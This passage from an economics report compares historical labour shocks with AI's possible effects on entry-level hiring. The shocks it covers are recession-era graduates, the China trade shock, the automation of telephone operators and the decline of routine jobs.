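Graduates who started work in the 1982 recession also died at higher rates from their late thirties, mainly from heart disease, liver disease, lung cancer and drug overdoses. *Life-Cycle Impacts of Graduating in a Recession* (Schwandt and von Wachter, 2023) links each additional percentage point of unemployment at entry to almost one more death a year per 10,000 people by age 48. If the difference lasted for life, the class of 1982 would die six to nine months sooner on average, about half the loss estimated for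 Pennsylvania men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs at 40. The estimates for graduates come from a single severe recession, so milder ones may do less harm.

### People who entered after 2008

Rothstein (2020), in *The Lost Generation?*, studied American college graduates up to age 40 and found that each extra percentage point of unemployment when they entered the job market lowered their wages by about 1.1% at ages 22 and 23. This effect had almost disappeared by 30. Higher unemployment at entry also lowered their chance of having a job for as long as the study followed them. The lasting part of this employment effect is only about 0.07 percentage points for each point of unemployment, but it adds up over a career.

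Judging by past recessions, starting work in a weak labour market explains the low wages of graduates who entered after 2008, but only about half of their shortfall in employment. Rothstein found that new graduates' employment, relative to that of older graduates, began to fall with those who entered around 2005, before the recession, and kept falling after it ended. The labour market was strong in 2015, but the employment rate of graduates who entered that year was 3 percentage points below the earlier trend.

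The cause of this decline is unknown, but it began about seventeen years before ChatGPT. If it has continued, some of today's graduates would be struggling to find work even without AI.

### The cost compared with a layoff

Von Wachter adds up the pay that Americans lose by starting work in a recession, discounting later years at 5%, the rate that Davis and von Wachter used for displaced workers. At that rate, ten years of constant pay are worth about 8.1 years' pay today. A severe recession, which raises unemployment by 5 percentage points, costs new college graduates about 5% of that, or 0.4 years' pay.

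| Group | Loss in years of pay | Years counted |
|---|---|---|
| College graduates entering in a severe recession | 0.4 | 10 |
| All entrants in a severe recession | 0.75 | 10 |
| Less educated entrants in a severe recession | 1.0 | 10 |
| Men displaced with unemployment below 5% | 1.06 | 20 |
| Men displaced, average | 1.71 | 20 |
| Men displaced with unemployment of 8% or more | 2.82 | 20 |

The gap between graduates' losses and displaced workers' losses is wider in dollars because entrants earn less. A graduate who averages $60,000 a year over the first decade loses $24,000. A displaced worker earning $80,000 a year loses between $84,800 and $225,600, depending on the unemployment rate.

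Comparing different periods makes entrants' losses look smaller than they are, because the ten-year figure leaves out the losses that return in middle age. The displaced men had also been with their employers longer than most workers, so they had more to lose.

Even so, entrants' combined losses can be very large. About 4 million Americans left high school or college in the summer of 2020. If that many people entered work in a severe recession and averaged $50,000 a year over the next decade, they would together lose about $150 billion. It would take about 665,000 layoffs, at a loss of $225,600 each, to equal that amount.

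The comparison is closer for a single occupation. In the earlier example, an occupation of 100,000 people shrinks by 15% over four years through attrition, and employers hire about 15,100 people. Suppose instead that demand falls 15% in the first year and then stays level. Employers lay off 7,000 people and hire nobody that year, then hire 6,800 a year over the next three years to replace leavers, or 20,400 in all. Slow attrition therefore prevents 7,000 layoffs but keeps out about 5,300 more entrants.

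At $84,800 each, the layoffs would cost about $594 million. Attrition would cost more only if each additional entrant it kept out lost more than about $111,000. The average loss is far lower, at $24,000, but it includes graduates who got the job they wanted despite the recession. If a fifth of graduates bore the whole loss, each would lose $120,000. Attrition is probably cheaper overall, but nobody knows how unevenly the losses fall, and it could cost the people it keeps out as much as a layoff would.

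### How far AI resembles a recession

Graduates recover from a recession largely by moving to jobs at better employers once hiring picks up. If AI permanently reduces hiring in an occupation, those jobs may never become available. If the 9% loss that Canadian graduates suffered in their first year lasted twenty years instead of fading, it would total about 1.2 years' pay, slightly more than displaced men lost when unemployment was below 5%.

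AI may also hurt graduates whom recessions usually spare. Von Wachter notes that people with degrees in high-earning subjects do best in a downturn, but many of the occupations most exposed to AI pay well and require a degree. A computer science graduate could normally expect to recover by moving to a better software firm within a few years, but not if those firms have also stopped hiring beginners.

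A recession reduces hiring in most fields at once, while AI leaves some almost untouched. A school-leaver who sees that few firms are hiring junior programmers can train as a nurse or an electrician and lose little. Someone in the final year of a computer science degree has already spent the time and the tuition fees. The heaviest losses should therefore fall on people who chose a field before its prospects changed, which for a four-year degree means about four graduating classes. Later students can avoid the field, but they need to guess correctly which occupations AI will affect next, and they will face more competition elsewhere if many others make the same choice.

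So far, the shock to American graduates as a whole has been much milder than a severe recession. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), puts unemployment among recent graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, and says AI may explain part of the rise. If each point did as much harm as a point of youth unemployment did in Canada, new graduates would start out earning about 3% less. The Census Bureau found that initial earnings fell 13% among graduates of the majors most exposed to AI, which is closer to the effect of a severe recession, whatever the cause.

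### The future supply of experienced workers

Employers who stop hiring beginners may later run short of experienced workers. The routine work that junior staff do, such as checking documents or fixing simple bugs, often covers the cost of having senior colleagues teach them. If AI does that work more cheaply, the employer gets less in return for teaching them. Each firm may also hope to recruit people its competitors have trained, but this fails if they all do the same.

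A shortage of experienced workers would take more than ten years to appear. In the earlier example, an occupation has 100,000 workers and 8% leave each year. About 43,400 of the workers have at least ten years' experience. If employers permanently halved hiring from 8,000 to 4,000 a year, that number wouldn't change for the first ten years, because everyone in the group would have started before the cut. It would be 17% lower after fifteen years and 28% lower after twenty. Once employers noticed the shortage, they would need another ten years to train replacements.

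Having fewer experienced workers is a problem only if employers still want as many of them. Senior employment kept growing at the AI-adopting firms that Hosseini and Lichtinger studied. If that continued for long enough without new juniors, there would be a shortage of experienced workers. Their pay would then rise, giving firms a reason to train more people, but only after a delay.

AI could also reduce how much experience people need. SIEPR describes a call centre where an AI assistant helped novices resolve 30% more problems an hour but didn't make the most skilled staff any faster. If beginners can do expert work with an assistant, employers need fewer veterans. Call centre problems are fairly standard, however, and SIEPR also describes a trial among Kenyan entrepreneurs in which the less skilled ones earned lower profits with an AI adviser than without one. They tended to follow generic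 advice that didn't suit their business, while stronger entrepreneurs picked out the suggestions that did.

The ten-year delay also gives AI time to improve. If it can do senior work before the shortage arrives, employers won't need the people they didn't train, and they will have less reason to keep their experienced workers.

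## The China trade shock

After China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, its exporters took a large and lasting share of the US market for goods such as furniture, clothing and toys. Economists call this the China trade shock, and they have followed the affected areas for almost twenty years. American factory workers could not expect hiring to pick up again, as graduates who start work in a recession usually can. Many existing workers lost their jobs when factories closed, but by 2019 most of the shortfall in factory workers was due to people never starting factory jobs there.

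### Comparing places

Chinese goods rose from 0.6% of US spending on goods in 1991 to 4.6% in 2007. Over the same period, the share of working-age Americans with a manufacturing job fell by a third, from 12.6% to 8.4%. National totals can't show how much of that fall China caused, because automation and other changes were under way at the same time. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, therefore compared commuting zones, groups of counties within which most people both live and work. In its simplest form, their measure of an area's exposure is:

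exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × growth in Chinese imports as a share of the US market for its goods)

Suppose a fifth of the workers in each of two towns have factory jobs. One town makes furniture and the other processes food. Chinese imports grow by 30% of the US market for furniture and by 1% of the market for processed food. The furniture town's exposure is 0.2 × 30 = 6, and the food town's is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Among real areas, the size of the manufacturing sector explains only about a quarter of the differences in exposure, and the rest depends on what the factories made.

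Imports can also rise because Americans want more of a product, which would help American factories as well as Chinese ones. To remove this effect, the researchers predicted each US industry's import growth from how much Chinese imports grew in eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. If imports of Chinese toys rose in all of them at once, the likely cause was a change in China.

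Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated that Chinese competition caused about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, their 2025 paper, still gives roughly that share, which leaves about three-quarters to other causes.

The 2013 study also compared an area at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. Between 2000 and 2007, the more exposed area lost an extra 4.5% of its manufacturing workers. The share of its adults in work fell by an extra 0.8 percentage points, and weekly earnings fell by an extra 0.8% or so. Spending per person on unemployment, disability and income support rose by an extra 2% to 3.5%. The increase in disability payments was over thirty times the increase in aid from the federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to trade. That aid is temporary,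 but most people who go on disability insurance stay on it until they retire or die.

### Lasting losses and a late recovery

China's share of the US market for manufactured goods grew more slowly after 2007, but the exposed areas didn't recover quickly. *The China shock*, a 2016 review by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, found that wages and labour-force participation there stayed low, and unemployment stayed high, for at least ten years.

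*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) extended the evidence to 2019 with Census Bureau records that link workers to their employers in 43 states. The table gives the paper's estimates for an area one standard deviation more exposed than average. The changes in jobs are percentages of the area's working-age population in 2000.

| Change since 2000, relative to an average area | By 2010 | By 2019 |
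|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.84 | −1.38 |
| Other jobs | +0.52 | +3.49 |
| All jobs | −0.32 | +2.11 |
| Share of working-age adults in work (percentage points) | −1.36 | −0.98 |

About 10.6% of working-age adults had a manufacturing job in 2000, so the loss by 2019 was roughly 13% of those jobs. The estimate for all jobs is much less certain, with a 95% range of about 0.1 to 4.1. The gap in the share of adults in work was clear in 2010 but was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero by 2019.

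An area's employment rate can fall even as it gains jobs if its population grows faster than its employment. For example, if an area with 1,000 working-age adults, 750 of whom have jobs, gains 21 jobs and 40 adults relative to other areas, its employment rate drops from 75% to about 74%. The working-age population of exposed areas grew by 3% to 5% more than elsewhere, mostly after 2010.

### Factory closures

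*Places versus people* doesn't show whether people resigned or were dismissed, because the Census records list employers and pay but no reasons for leaving. *U.S. job flows and the China shock* (Asquith, Goswami and colleagues, 2019) comes closer. It uses records of American workplaces from 1992 to 2011 to separate the changes in employment that come from workplaces opening, expanding, contracting and closing. The China shock reduced employment mainly through closures.

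When a factory closes, everyone who still works there loses their job, so attrition can't have been the main path for incumbents at plants that closed. But manufacturing as a whole shrank slowly. In the 43 states that Autor and colleagues studied, manufacturing employment fell from 17.1 million in 2000 to 12.2 million in 2019, an average of less than 2% a year. Even if the whole decline had happened in the first ten years, it would have averaged only 3.3% a year. An occupation with an exit rate of 8%, as in the earlier example, could shrink at either rate without any layoffs.

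Demand fell so unevenly across manufacturers that attrition didn't prevent layoffs. A furniture plant in North Carolina could lose all its customers while a food plant in Ohio was still replacing people who retired. The Ohio vacancies were little use to furniture workers who lived hundreds of miles away and had different skills. The number of layoffs therefore depends on both how fast demand falls on average and how unevenly it falls across employers.

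### The missing entrants

Autor and colleagues split the change in employment between 2000 and 2019 by where workers came from and where they went. The table again gives each part as a percentage of the working-age population in 2000. A negative number means fewer people arrived or more left than in an average area.

| Source of the change, 2000–2019 | Manufacturing | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
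| People under 18 in 2000 who took jobs | −0.75 | +2.43 |
| Workers who arrived from jobs in other areas | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| Adults with no recorded job in 2000 who took jobs | −0.07 | +1.11 |
| Net moves from manufacturing to other local industries | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Workers who left for jobs in other areas | +0.14 | +0.15 |
| Workers who left employment | −0.04 | −0.38 |
| Workers who passed the age of 64 | −0.15 | +0.25 |
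| Total | −1.38 | +3.49 |

More than half of the fall in manufacturing employment came from young people who didn't take factory jobs. The share rises to about four-fifths when it also includes people from other areas and people without jobs who didn't move into manufacturing. Existing factory workers who moved into other local industries account for only a seventh.

These figures can be reconciled with the evidence on closures. Suppose a factory with 400 workers closed in 2003. If it had survived, perhaps 300 of them would have retired or moved on by 2019, and younger people would have taken their places. A comparison of 2000 with 2019 would therefore show 300 missing entrants and 100 missing incumbents, even though 400 people lost their jobs. The accounting also treats anyone over 64 in 2019 as having aged out, so a man who lost his job at 53 in 2003 and never worked again isn't counted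 among the workers who left employment.

The early years look more like a wave of layoffs. At its peak, the movement of manufacturing workers out of employment accounted for about a third of the initial fall in factory jobs. That contribution then shrank almost to nothing, while the manufacturing gap grew from 0.84 in 2010 to 1.38 in 2019. Reduced hiring probably caused most of that growth, since Chinese competition was no longer increasing much.

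A closure therefore displaces the current workers at once and, over the next twenty years, deprives younger people of the jobs those workers would have vacated. Estimates of displaced workers' losses omit the harm to younger people.

Young people without a college degree seem to have borne most of that second harm. Their entry into manufacturing fell by 0.79, and their entry into other local industries didn't rise to make up for it, although that estimate is imprecise. All of the extra young people who took jobs outside manufacturing were college graduates. The study's records can't show what became of the young people who would once have gone into the factories, or how much they lost. Some may have found work elsewhere.

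### What happened to the factory workers

To follow incumbents more directly, Autor and colleagues tracked everyone who worked in manufacturing in 2000 and was still under 65 in each later year. By 2010, nearly 10 fewer of every 1,000 had a job in an area one standard deviation more exposed than average than in an average area. By 2019 the difference was about 3 in 1,000, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

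The kinds of work they did had changed more. For every 1,000 of these workers, 12 fewer were still in manufacturing in the same area and 25 more were in other local industries. Sixteen fewer had a job in another area, although economists had expected workers to leave for places with better prospects. Autor and colleagues offer three possible reasons. People may have lacked the money to move or been reluctant to leave family and friends. Benefits and falling local living costs may have made it easier to stay. The places they would have moved to may also have been losing factories.

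Their earnings prospects worsened too. Among those who began in the middle third of American earners, 19 fewer in every 1,000 had reached the top third by 2019. About two-thirds of this shortfall was among people who had stayed in manufacturing in the same area, so workers could miss out on higher earnings even if they kept their jobs. Employment and pay had largely recovered by then for workers who started in the top third.

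These differences look small next to the losses that Davis and von Wachter found after mass layoffs, but they are averages over all manufacturing workers in an area, including those whose factories never faced Chinese competition. A displaced worker could lose far more than the average.

The jobs that exposed areas gained after 2010 were mostly in health care, education, shops and restaurants. About 62% of the net gain was in jobs in the bottom third of the earnings distribution, and 6% was in the top third. Women accounted for nearly three-quarters of the net gain, and graduates accounted for about nine-tenths. Many of the jobs went to young Hispanic Americans and to immigrants in their first American job.

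Autor and colleagues suggest that the ageing factory workers helped create some of this work. As they retired, federal pensions and health insurance brought money into the area, which paid for nurses and care staff, whose children needed teachers. The researchers haven't tested this explanation, but it fits their finding that the numbers of both children and old people grew.

### Marriage, children and deaths

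Job losses on this scale also affected families. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2019) found that the decline of manufacturing reduced young men's value as marriage partners. Fewer people married, and more children lived in poverty or with a single parent. Pierce and Schott (2020) found that deaths linked to risky behaviour, such as drug overdoses, rose in places more exposed to Chinese competition. Autor and colleagues cite both results, along with evidence that exposed areas collected less tax and cut public services, and that their voters moved towards political extremes.

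This evidence compares places, so it can't establish whether the harm came from layoffs or from a lack of vacancies. Sullivan and von Wachter's study of Pennsylvania makes layoffs a plausible cause of some of the deaths. The effect on marriage is harder to attribute to displaced workers alone, because many of the young men were at an age to be looking for a first factory job. Most of this research covers the years up to 2007, and Autor and colleagues say the lasting effects on health, crime and poverty are still unknown.

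### Gains elsewhere

The main objection to these studies is that they measure only differences between places. If cheap Chinese goods had raised employment by 1% in every area, a comparison of more and less exposed areas would miss the gain. Americans everywhere also paid lower prices. The estimates therefore don't show whether trade with China made the country as a whole better or worse off.

Some economists argue that trade created jobs on balance. Feenstra and colleagues estimated in 2019 that globalisation had increased US manufacturing employment during the 2000s once exports were included. Autor and colleagues reply that this is hard to reconcile with the steep fall in manufacturing employment over those years. In their 2016 review, Autor, Dorn and Hanson found no sign that growth in other industries was offsetting the losses. Later data show such growth in the areas exposed to Chinese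 imports, but it took more than ten years and mostly benefited people other than the workers who had lost their jobs.

Bloom and colleagues (2024) found that about 40% of the jobs that shifted from manufacturing to services because of Chinese competition did so within the same firms. A company might close a factory in one state and expand its design or sales offices in another. The new service jobs offset some of the losses for firms and for national employment, but they did little for the factory workers. Census records show that few of them moved into service jobs with the same employer.

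The exposed areas might also have recovered because they were going to grow anyway, regardless of trade. When Autor and colleagues controlled for each area's population growth before 1990, the extra growth in working-age population fell from about 5% to 3%. The remaining difference is sizeable, but the drop suggests that older trends contributed to the original one.

Other countries' experience shows that the effect on jobs depended on more than imports. Germany and Switzerland lost fewer manufacturing jobs because they sold much more to China. In Japan, areas whose industries faced rapid import growth gained jobs, partly because their factories could buy cheaper Chinese parts.

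### Where AI-exposed jobs are

AI-exposed work is spread more widely than the factories that competed with China. Hospitals, schools and small firms in almost every town employ secretaries and bookkeepers. Software development is more concentrated, and the strongest local sign of trouble so far is the rise in unemployment claims in the San Francisco Bay Area, though the technology slump accounts for part of that rise.

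If job losses are spread thinly, few towns should suffer the way furniture towns did. A bookkeeper who loses a job in a town where most other employers are doing well can look for different work nearby, and the local shops keep most of their customers. But moving would help a bookkeeper less than it could have helped a furniture worker with general factory skills, because demand for bookkeepers would be falling everywhere.

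Chinese furniture imports replace the whole product of an American factory, while AI usually takes over some of the tasks inside a firm that keeps selling to its customers. A hospital that needs 5% fewer clerks each year can stop replacing those who leave. Attrition can absorb much more of the decline when thousands of employers each need slightly fewer workers than when a few hundred employers need no workers at all.

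This protection is weaker at firms that sell the exposed work itself. If the customers of a translation agency or a call-centre contractor switch to AI, the firm may close, as the furniture plants did, and lay off its staff even if total demand for the occupation is falling slowly. Call centres are often large employers in small towns, so some towns could still lose many jobs at once.

Many workers exposed to AI are graduates, whereas the factory workers who lost most from Chinese competition had no degree and seldom moved away. In the areas hit by that competition, graduates became more likely to leave for jobs elsewhere, while people without degrees became less likely to leave. Exposed graduates may therefore adjust faster than the factory workers did, if employers in other occupations will hire them. Clerical workers without degrees are more like the factory workers.

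## The automation of telephone operators

Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced local operators with machines in over half of the US telephone network, one city at a time. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) found that the women who already worked as operators were harmed most. Young women who would once have become operators mostly found other work, much as young graduates did in places hit by Chinese imports, but their success depended on whether other local employers were hiring them.

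### From switchboard to dial

Before automation, an operator connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T was the country's largest employer in the early 1920s, and operators made up about half of its staff. About 4% of young, white, American-born working women were operators. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940, so the research mainly concerns white women. The job paid about as well as typing, and turnover was up to 40% a year, according to internal AT&T memos.

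Dial telephones let callers connect their own calls. Each turn of the dial sent an electrical pulse to equipment at the exchange, which selected the right line. Inventors had built such systems by the early 1890s, and small rural companies used them long before AT&T's big-city exchanges did, according to the Richmond Fed. AT&T began recommending dial systems to its regional companies in 1917, when it expected the systems to cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80%. The remaining operators would handle long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, which took more experience.

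Preparing an exchange for automation took two or three years, but the changeover, called a cutover, took a few minutes, usually at midnight on a Saturday. By the next morning, the exchange needed far fewer operators.

### Comparing cities

Feigenbaum and Gross dated the cutovers from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They concentrated on 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because these usually switched all at once. By 1940, 261 of them had done so. Using census records for the whole population from 1910 to 1940, they estimated:

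effect of a cutover = change in cities that switched − change in similar-sized cities that hadn't

The subtraction removes trends that affected young women everywhere, such as staying longer at school. The result could still mislead if AT&T had chosen cities where women's employment was about to grow. But a city's size explained the timing far better than anything else, because switchboards became unwieldy as the number of possible connections grew. Some of the timing was nearly arbitrary. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, didn't switch until March 1939. Young women's employment had followed similar paths in both groups of cities before the cutovers, and controlling for expected job growth didn't change the results.

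### Young women who would have become operators

After a cutover, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 immediately fell by 50% to 80% and didn't recover. This removed nearly 2% of the jobs that young, white, American-born women held in the city.

High turnover made the loss of openings much larger than the loss of existing jobs. For example, an exchange with 100 operators and 40% annual turnover hires 40 women a year. If it needs only 30 operators after the cutover and turnover stays the same, it hires 12 a year. Over ten years it offers 280 fewer openings, though at most 70 women can lose their jobs on the night of the cutover. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that cutovers may have eliminated a potential first job for as many as 10% to 15% of women in the generations most affected.

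Yet the share of young women in work barely changed, rising by an estimated 0.03 percentage points. The table shows how a cutover changed the share of working young women in each job, in percentage points.

| Occupation | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |
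| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Sales clerks | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| Other office clerks | −0.21 | −0.31 |

Women in their early twenties often moved into secretarial work, which paid about the same as operating a switchboard. Teenagers kept working, but were more likely to end up in restaurants, which paid less. The typical pay of the occupations women held fell by about 2% for working women aged 16 to 20 but hardly changed for those aged 21 to 25.

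The employment estimate has a wide 95% range, from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9. The lost operator jobs amounted to 0.66 points on the same scale, so the employment figures alone can't rule out that each lost job left one young woman out of work. However, the growth of secretarial and restaurant work makes this unlikely.

Feigenbaum and Gross think other jobs grew because employers found new uses for young women who had become easier to hire. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. In the working-paper version, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) also found that the number of newspaper job advertisements for typists and waitresses rose by about 20% after a cutover, though the number for secretaries and stenographers did not. They found no sign that wages fell in these occupations, but their wage data are too imprecise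 to rule out a change of 10%.

*Automation and the Future of Young Workers* (Feigenbaum and Gross 2021), another version of the study, acknowledges that demand for women in offices was already growing and may have lessened the harm from automation. This growth can't easily explain the difference between cities, because it also occurred where AT&T hadn't yet automated. But it may have helped employers take on the extra women.

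### Women who were already operators

Researchers can rarely follow women through old censuses, because most changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross got around this with FamilySearch, a website where people attach historical records to their ancestors' pages. If someone had attached a woman's 1920 and 1930 census entries to her page, the researchers could follow her even if her surname had changed. They traced about 27,500 operators over ten years, roughly 17% of those they looked for, and weighted the results to represent the rest.

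They matched these operators with other working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhood, then calculated:

effect of a cutover = gap between operators and neighbours in cities that switched − the same gap in cities that didn't

The table shows the effects, in percentage points, on women who were operators in the earlier census, grouped by their age at that time.

| Outcome ten years later | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 | Ages 26 and over |
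|---|---|---|---|
| Still a telephone operator | −5.0 | −8.3 | −12.0 |
| In work | −2.8 | −3.2 | −7.5 |
| In a lower-paying occupation, among those working | +6.2 | +18.6 | +6.1 |

Losses were largest among operators aged 26 or over. For every 100 of them in cities that switched, 12 fewer were still operators ten years later than in cities that hadn't, and 7 or 8 fewer were working at all. More than half of the women who lost this career seem to have left paid work. The employment estimates for the two younger groups are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and so is the estimate of the oldest group's shift into lower-paying occupations. Across all ages, women who kept working were in occupations that paid about 5% less than those of former operators in cities that hadn't switched. Operators from cities that switched were also more likely to move away, especially the older ones.

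These losses aren't comparable to the earnings losses of 15% or more that American workers suffered after mass layoffs, although they look smaller. The census didn't record earnings until 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross used the typical pay of each occupation, which misses any pay cut within an occupation. Their averages also include women who had left the switchboard years before the cutover. Women who were still working there on the night of the cutover probably lost much more.

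### How AT&T reduced its staff

Feigenbaum and Gross's figures suggest that AT&T relied heavily on hiring fewer young women, though they don't divide the fall in operators between attrition, transfers and dismissals. The telephone industry employed about 182,000 operators in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940, an average decline of 1.7% a year, far below turnover. Over the same decade, the number of operators who were young, white, American-born women fell from about 108,000 to 42,000, while the number of other operators, most of them older women, rose from about 74,000 to 110,000. A workforce ages in this way when a company stops hiring and keeps its existing staff.

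The linked census records support this. A cutover reduced the number of young operators by 50% to 80%, but made women who were already operators only about a third less likely to be operators ten years later. Some probably stayed to do the work that still required experience, and others may have moved to exchanges elsewhere.

In the 1920s, AT&T also avoided creating many jobs that a growing telephone network would otherwise have required. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) calculated that AT&T's operating companies would have needed 69,421 more operators in 1930 if each operator had still handled only as many calls as in 1921. The industry added about 47,000 operators during that decade, so the 69,421 figure mostly represents women AT&T never hired.

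Attrition was harder to use at a single exchange. Operators connected every local call until the night of the cutover, so leaving posts empty for two years beforehand would have ruined the service. Managers could instead fill vacancies with temporary staff or arrange transfers. In Auckland, New Zealand, about 150 women worked at the central exchange shortly before its cutover in 1925. Papers Past's *The Telephone Girls* reports that many were temporary, and that most of the temporary staff were expected to lose their jobs. Hansard's *Post Office Telephonists* records a British minister telling Parliament that other exchanges had generally absorbed staff made redundant by automatic switching. The number of permanent telephonists in Britain fell by about 5% during 1932. Governments ran both services, so AT&T may have acted differently.

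AT&T's companies did dismiss some operators. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a 1933 report by the Women's Bureau, part of the US Department of Labor, which surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs in other industries, which leaves 27 in neither group. Many had spent time unemployed and earned less afterwards. Telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find them work. The survey included only women who had lost their jobs, so it does not show how many others kept theirs.

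The argument over dismissals continued after the late 1940s, when AT&T employed more than 350,000 operators. According to *Telephone Operators*, an article in ETHW, an online history of engineering, unions accused the company of causing unemployment through technology. AT&T replied that it had cut most of the jobs by not replacing people who quit or retired.

### Cities where other jobs didn't grow

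Employment among young women entering the workforce did not recover everywhere. Feigenbaum and Gross found that automation tended to reduce it in cities that depended heavily on manufacturing. Factories there mostly employed men, so local employers may have had less reason to create office jobs for young women.

Young women's employment also fell after cutovers in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest. The researchers found that the effect of a cutover worsened steadily with the severity of the slump, which they measured by the drop in local retail sales between 1929 and 1933. The effect did not vary with how far electricity and cars had spread.

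The machines did the same work in all of these cities, but demand from other employers for the young women whom the telephone company no longer hired varied. Attrition therefore did entrants little lasting harm where other entry-level jobs were growing, but it could keep them out of work where those jobs were not growing.

In today's low-hire, low-fire American market, young people who can't get AI-exposed jobs may therefore have trouble finding alternatives, even though unemployment is low.

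### Why AI could be harder to absorb

Telephone operating was a large occupation, but it accounted for only a few per cent of young women's jobs. Restaurants and offices in a small city could hire that many people. By comparison, AI-exposed occupations employed more than half of the young workers in ADP's payroll data. AI may never remove most of those jobs, but removing even a small proportion of them would affect a larger share of young workers than AT&T's automation did.

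The dial also automated only one task. A young woman who couldn't become an operator could learn to type, which no machine was about to take over. Language models can do part of the work of typists, bookkeepers and customer service staff, so someone shut out of one office job may find employers cutting back on the others. Restaurant work is much less exposed to language models, but in the dial era the youngest women took a loss in pay there.

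Operators were unusually likely to quit, so AT&T had to dismiss fewer of them. Many women in this period gave up paid work after marrying. Only 41% of the operators and matched neighbours whom Feigenbaum and Gross traced were working ten years later. Some operators would have left anyway, so losing the job changed their later employment less than it would for a programmer or bookkeeper who expects to work for another thirty years. The employment figures don't distinguish women who were glad to stop working from those who gave up looking.

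Automation also spread slowly, and AT&T did not finish replacing manual switchboards until 1978. In separate research, Feigenbaum and Gross found that operators' work was closely tied to nearly everything else AT&T did, and that automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets. During the transition, an experienced operator could move to a city that still used manual switchboards. AI adoption may face similar obstacles inside firms, but a new model becomes available to employers everywhere at once.

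Operators faced a more sudden change than most office workers are likely to face, because few employers could hand over most of an occupation's work to AI in a single night. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that slower automation gives young people more time to choose other careers. Slower change also gives employers more time to shrink by attrition, although workers leave most occupations far less often than operators left theirs.

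## Slow declines in routine jobs, Swedish occupations and German factories

Most occupations shrink over decades, although a telephone exchange could lose most of its operators' work overnight. Studies of American routine jobs, Swedish occupations and German factories find that employers responded to slow declines mainly by hiring fewer people, and that the average worker already in these jobs lost little. Americans who lost routine jobs and couldn't get back into that kind of work did much worse than average, as did Swedes who were already among the lowest paid in their occupation.

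### American routine jobs

Economists call a job routine if someone can do it by following well-defined instructions, as many machine operators and clerks do. Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014), in *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, used the monthly Current Population Survey to find out how such jobs disappeared in the United States between 1976 and 2012. They measured how often people moved between work, unemployment and being outside the labour force. Leaving aside direct moves from other occupations, the bookkeeping is:

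routine jobs next month = routine jobs × (1 − leaving rate) + unemployed people × their entry rate + people outside the labour force × their entry rate

The researchers then recalculated the history of routine employment with some of these rates frozen at their levels before the decline. The decline began around 1980 for manual jobs and around 1990 for office and sales jobs. If freezing a rate prevents much of the decline, the change in that rate was important.

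Routine employment fell from a peak of 36.1% of the population to 32.0% in early 2007 and 27.0% at the end of 2012. The table shows how much smaller the fall would have been if each rate had stayed constant.

| Rate frozen at its earlier level | Share of the fall to early 2007 | Share of the fall to the end of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people taking routine jobs | 17% | 37% |
| People outside the labour force taking routine jobs | 5% | 29% |
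| Routine workers leaving the labour force | 12% | 0% |
| All three | 34% | 64% |

Over the whole period, nearly all of the decline that these rates explain came from fewer people entering routine jobs. Before 2007, an increase in people leaving the labour force also contributed, but changes in the rate at which routine workers became unemployed explained almost none of the decline. About a third of the decline remains unexplained. These calculations leave out direct moves between occupations, because a redesign of the survey in 1994 made earlier and later figures hard to compare.

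Young people account for more of the change than any other group. The researchers report in a VoxEU summary that the chance of moving into a routine job fell most among people aged 16 to 34. Population ageing and rising education explain at most 30% of the decline in routine manual jobs and less than 10% of the decline in routine office and sales jobs.

Gschwendt's *Routine job dynamics in the Swiss labor market* found a similar pattern in Switzerland between 1992 and 2018. Routine employment fell almost entirely because fewer people entered it from other occupations or from outside the labour force, rather than because more people left.

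### Laid-off workers who couldn't return

These results look like attrition, but a steady rate of job loss doesn't mean that employers laid nobody off. Some routine workers lose their jobs every month, even in good years. In the 1970s many of them soon found another routine job, but fewer did later.

Cortes and colleagues attribute about half of the effect in the table's first row to unemployed people whose last job was also routine. The share of unemployed routine manual workers who found another routine manual job each month fell from 23.1% in the late 1970s to 13.9% between mid-2009 and 2012. Among office and sales workers, the rate halved from 15.8% to 7.9%, while in non-routine occupations it fell by only about 3 percentage points. Many of the people who no longer entered routine work were therefore experienced workers who had lost a job rather than young people looking for their first.

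This also helps reconcile the study with separate work by two of its authors, Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, who found that routine jobs disappear mostly in recessions. Routine manual employment fell in every American recession from 1980 onwards and didn't recover in the expansions that followed. Office and sales jobs began to follow the same pattern in the early 1990s. More than half of the fall in routine employment between its peak and 2012 came after early 2007, a period that includes the deepest of these recessions.

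Suppose employers in an occupation of 100 people lay off 10 in every recession. If they hire 10 back in the recovery, employment returns to 100. If they hire back only 4, it reaches only 94. Nearly all of the visible loss occurs during the recession, even though employers lay off no more people than before and the change is that they hire fewer people back afterwards. Cortes and colleagues find this pattern. The entry rates they studied changed little from one recession to the next but fell in the expansions.

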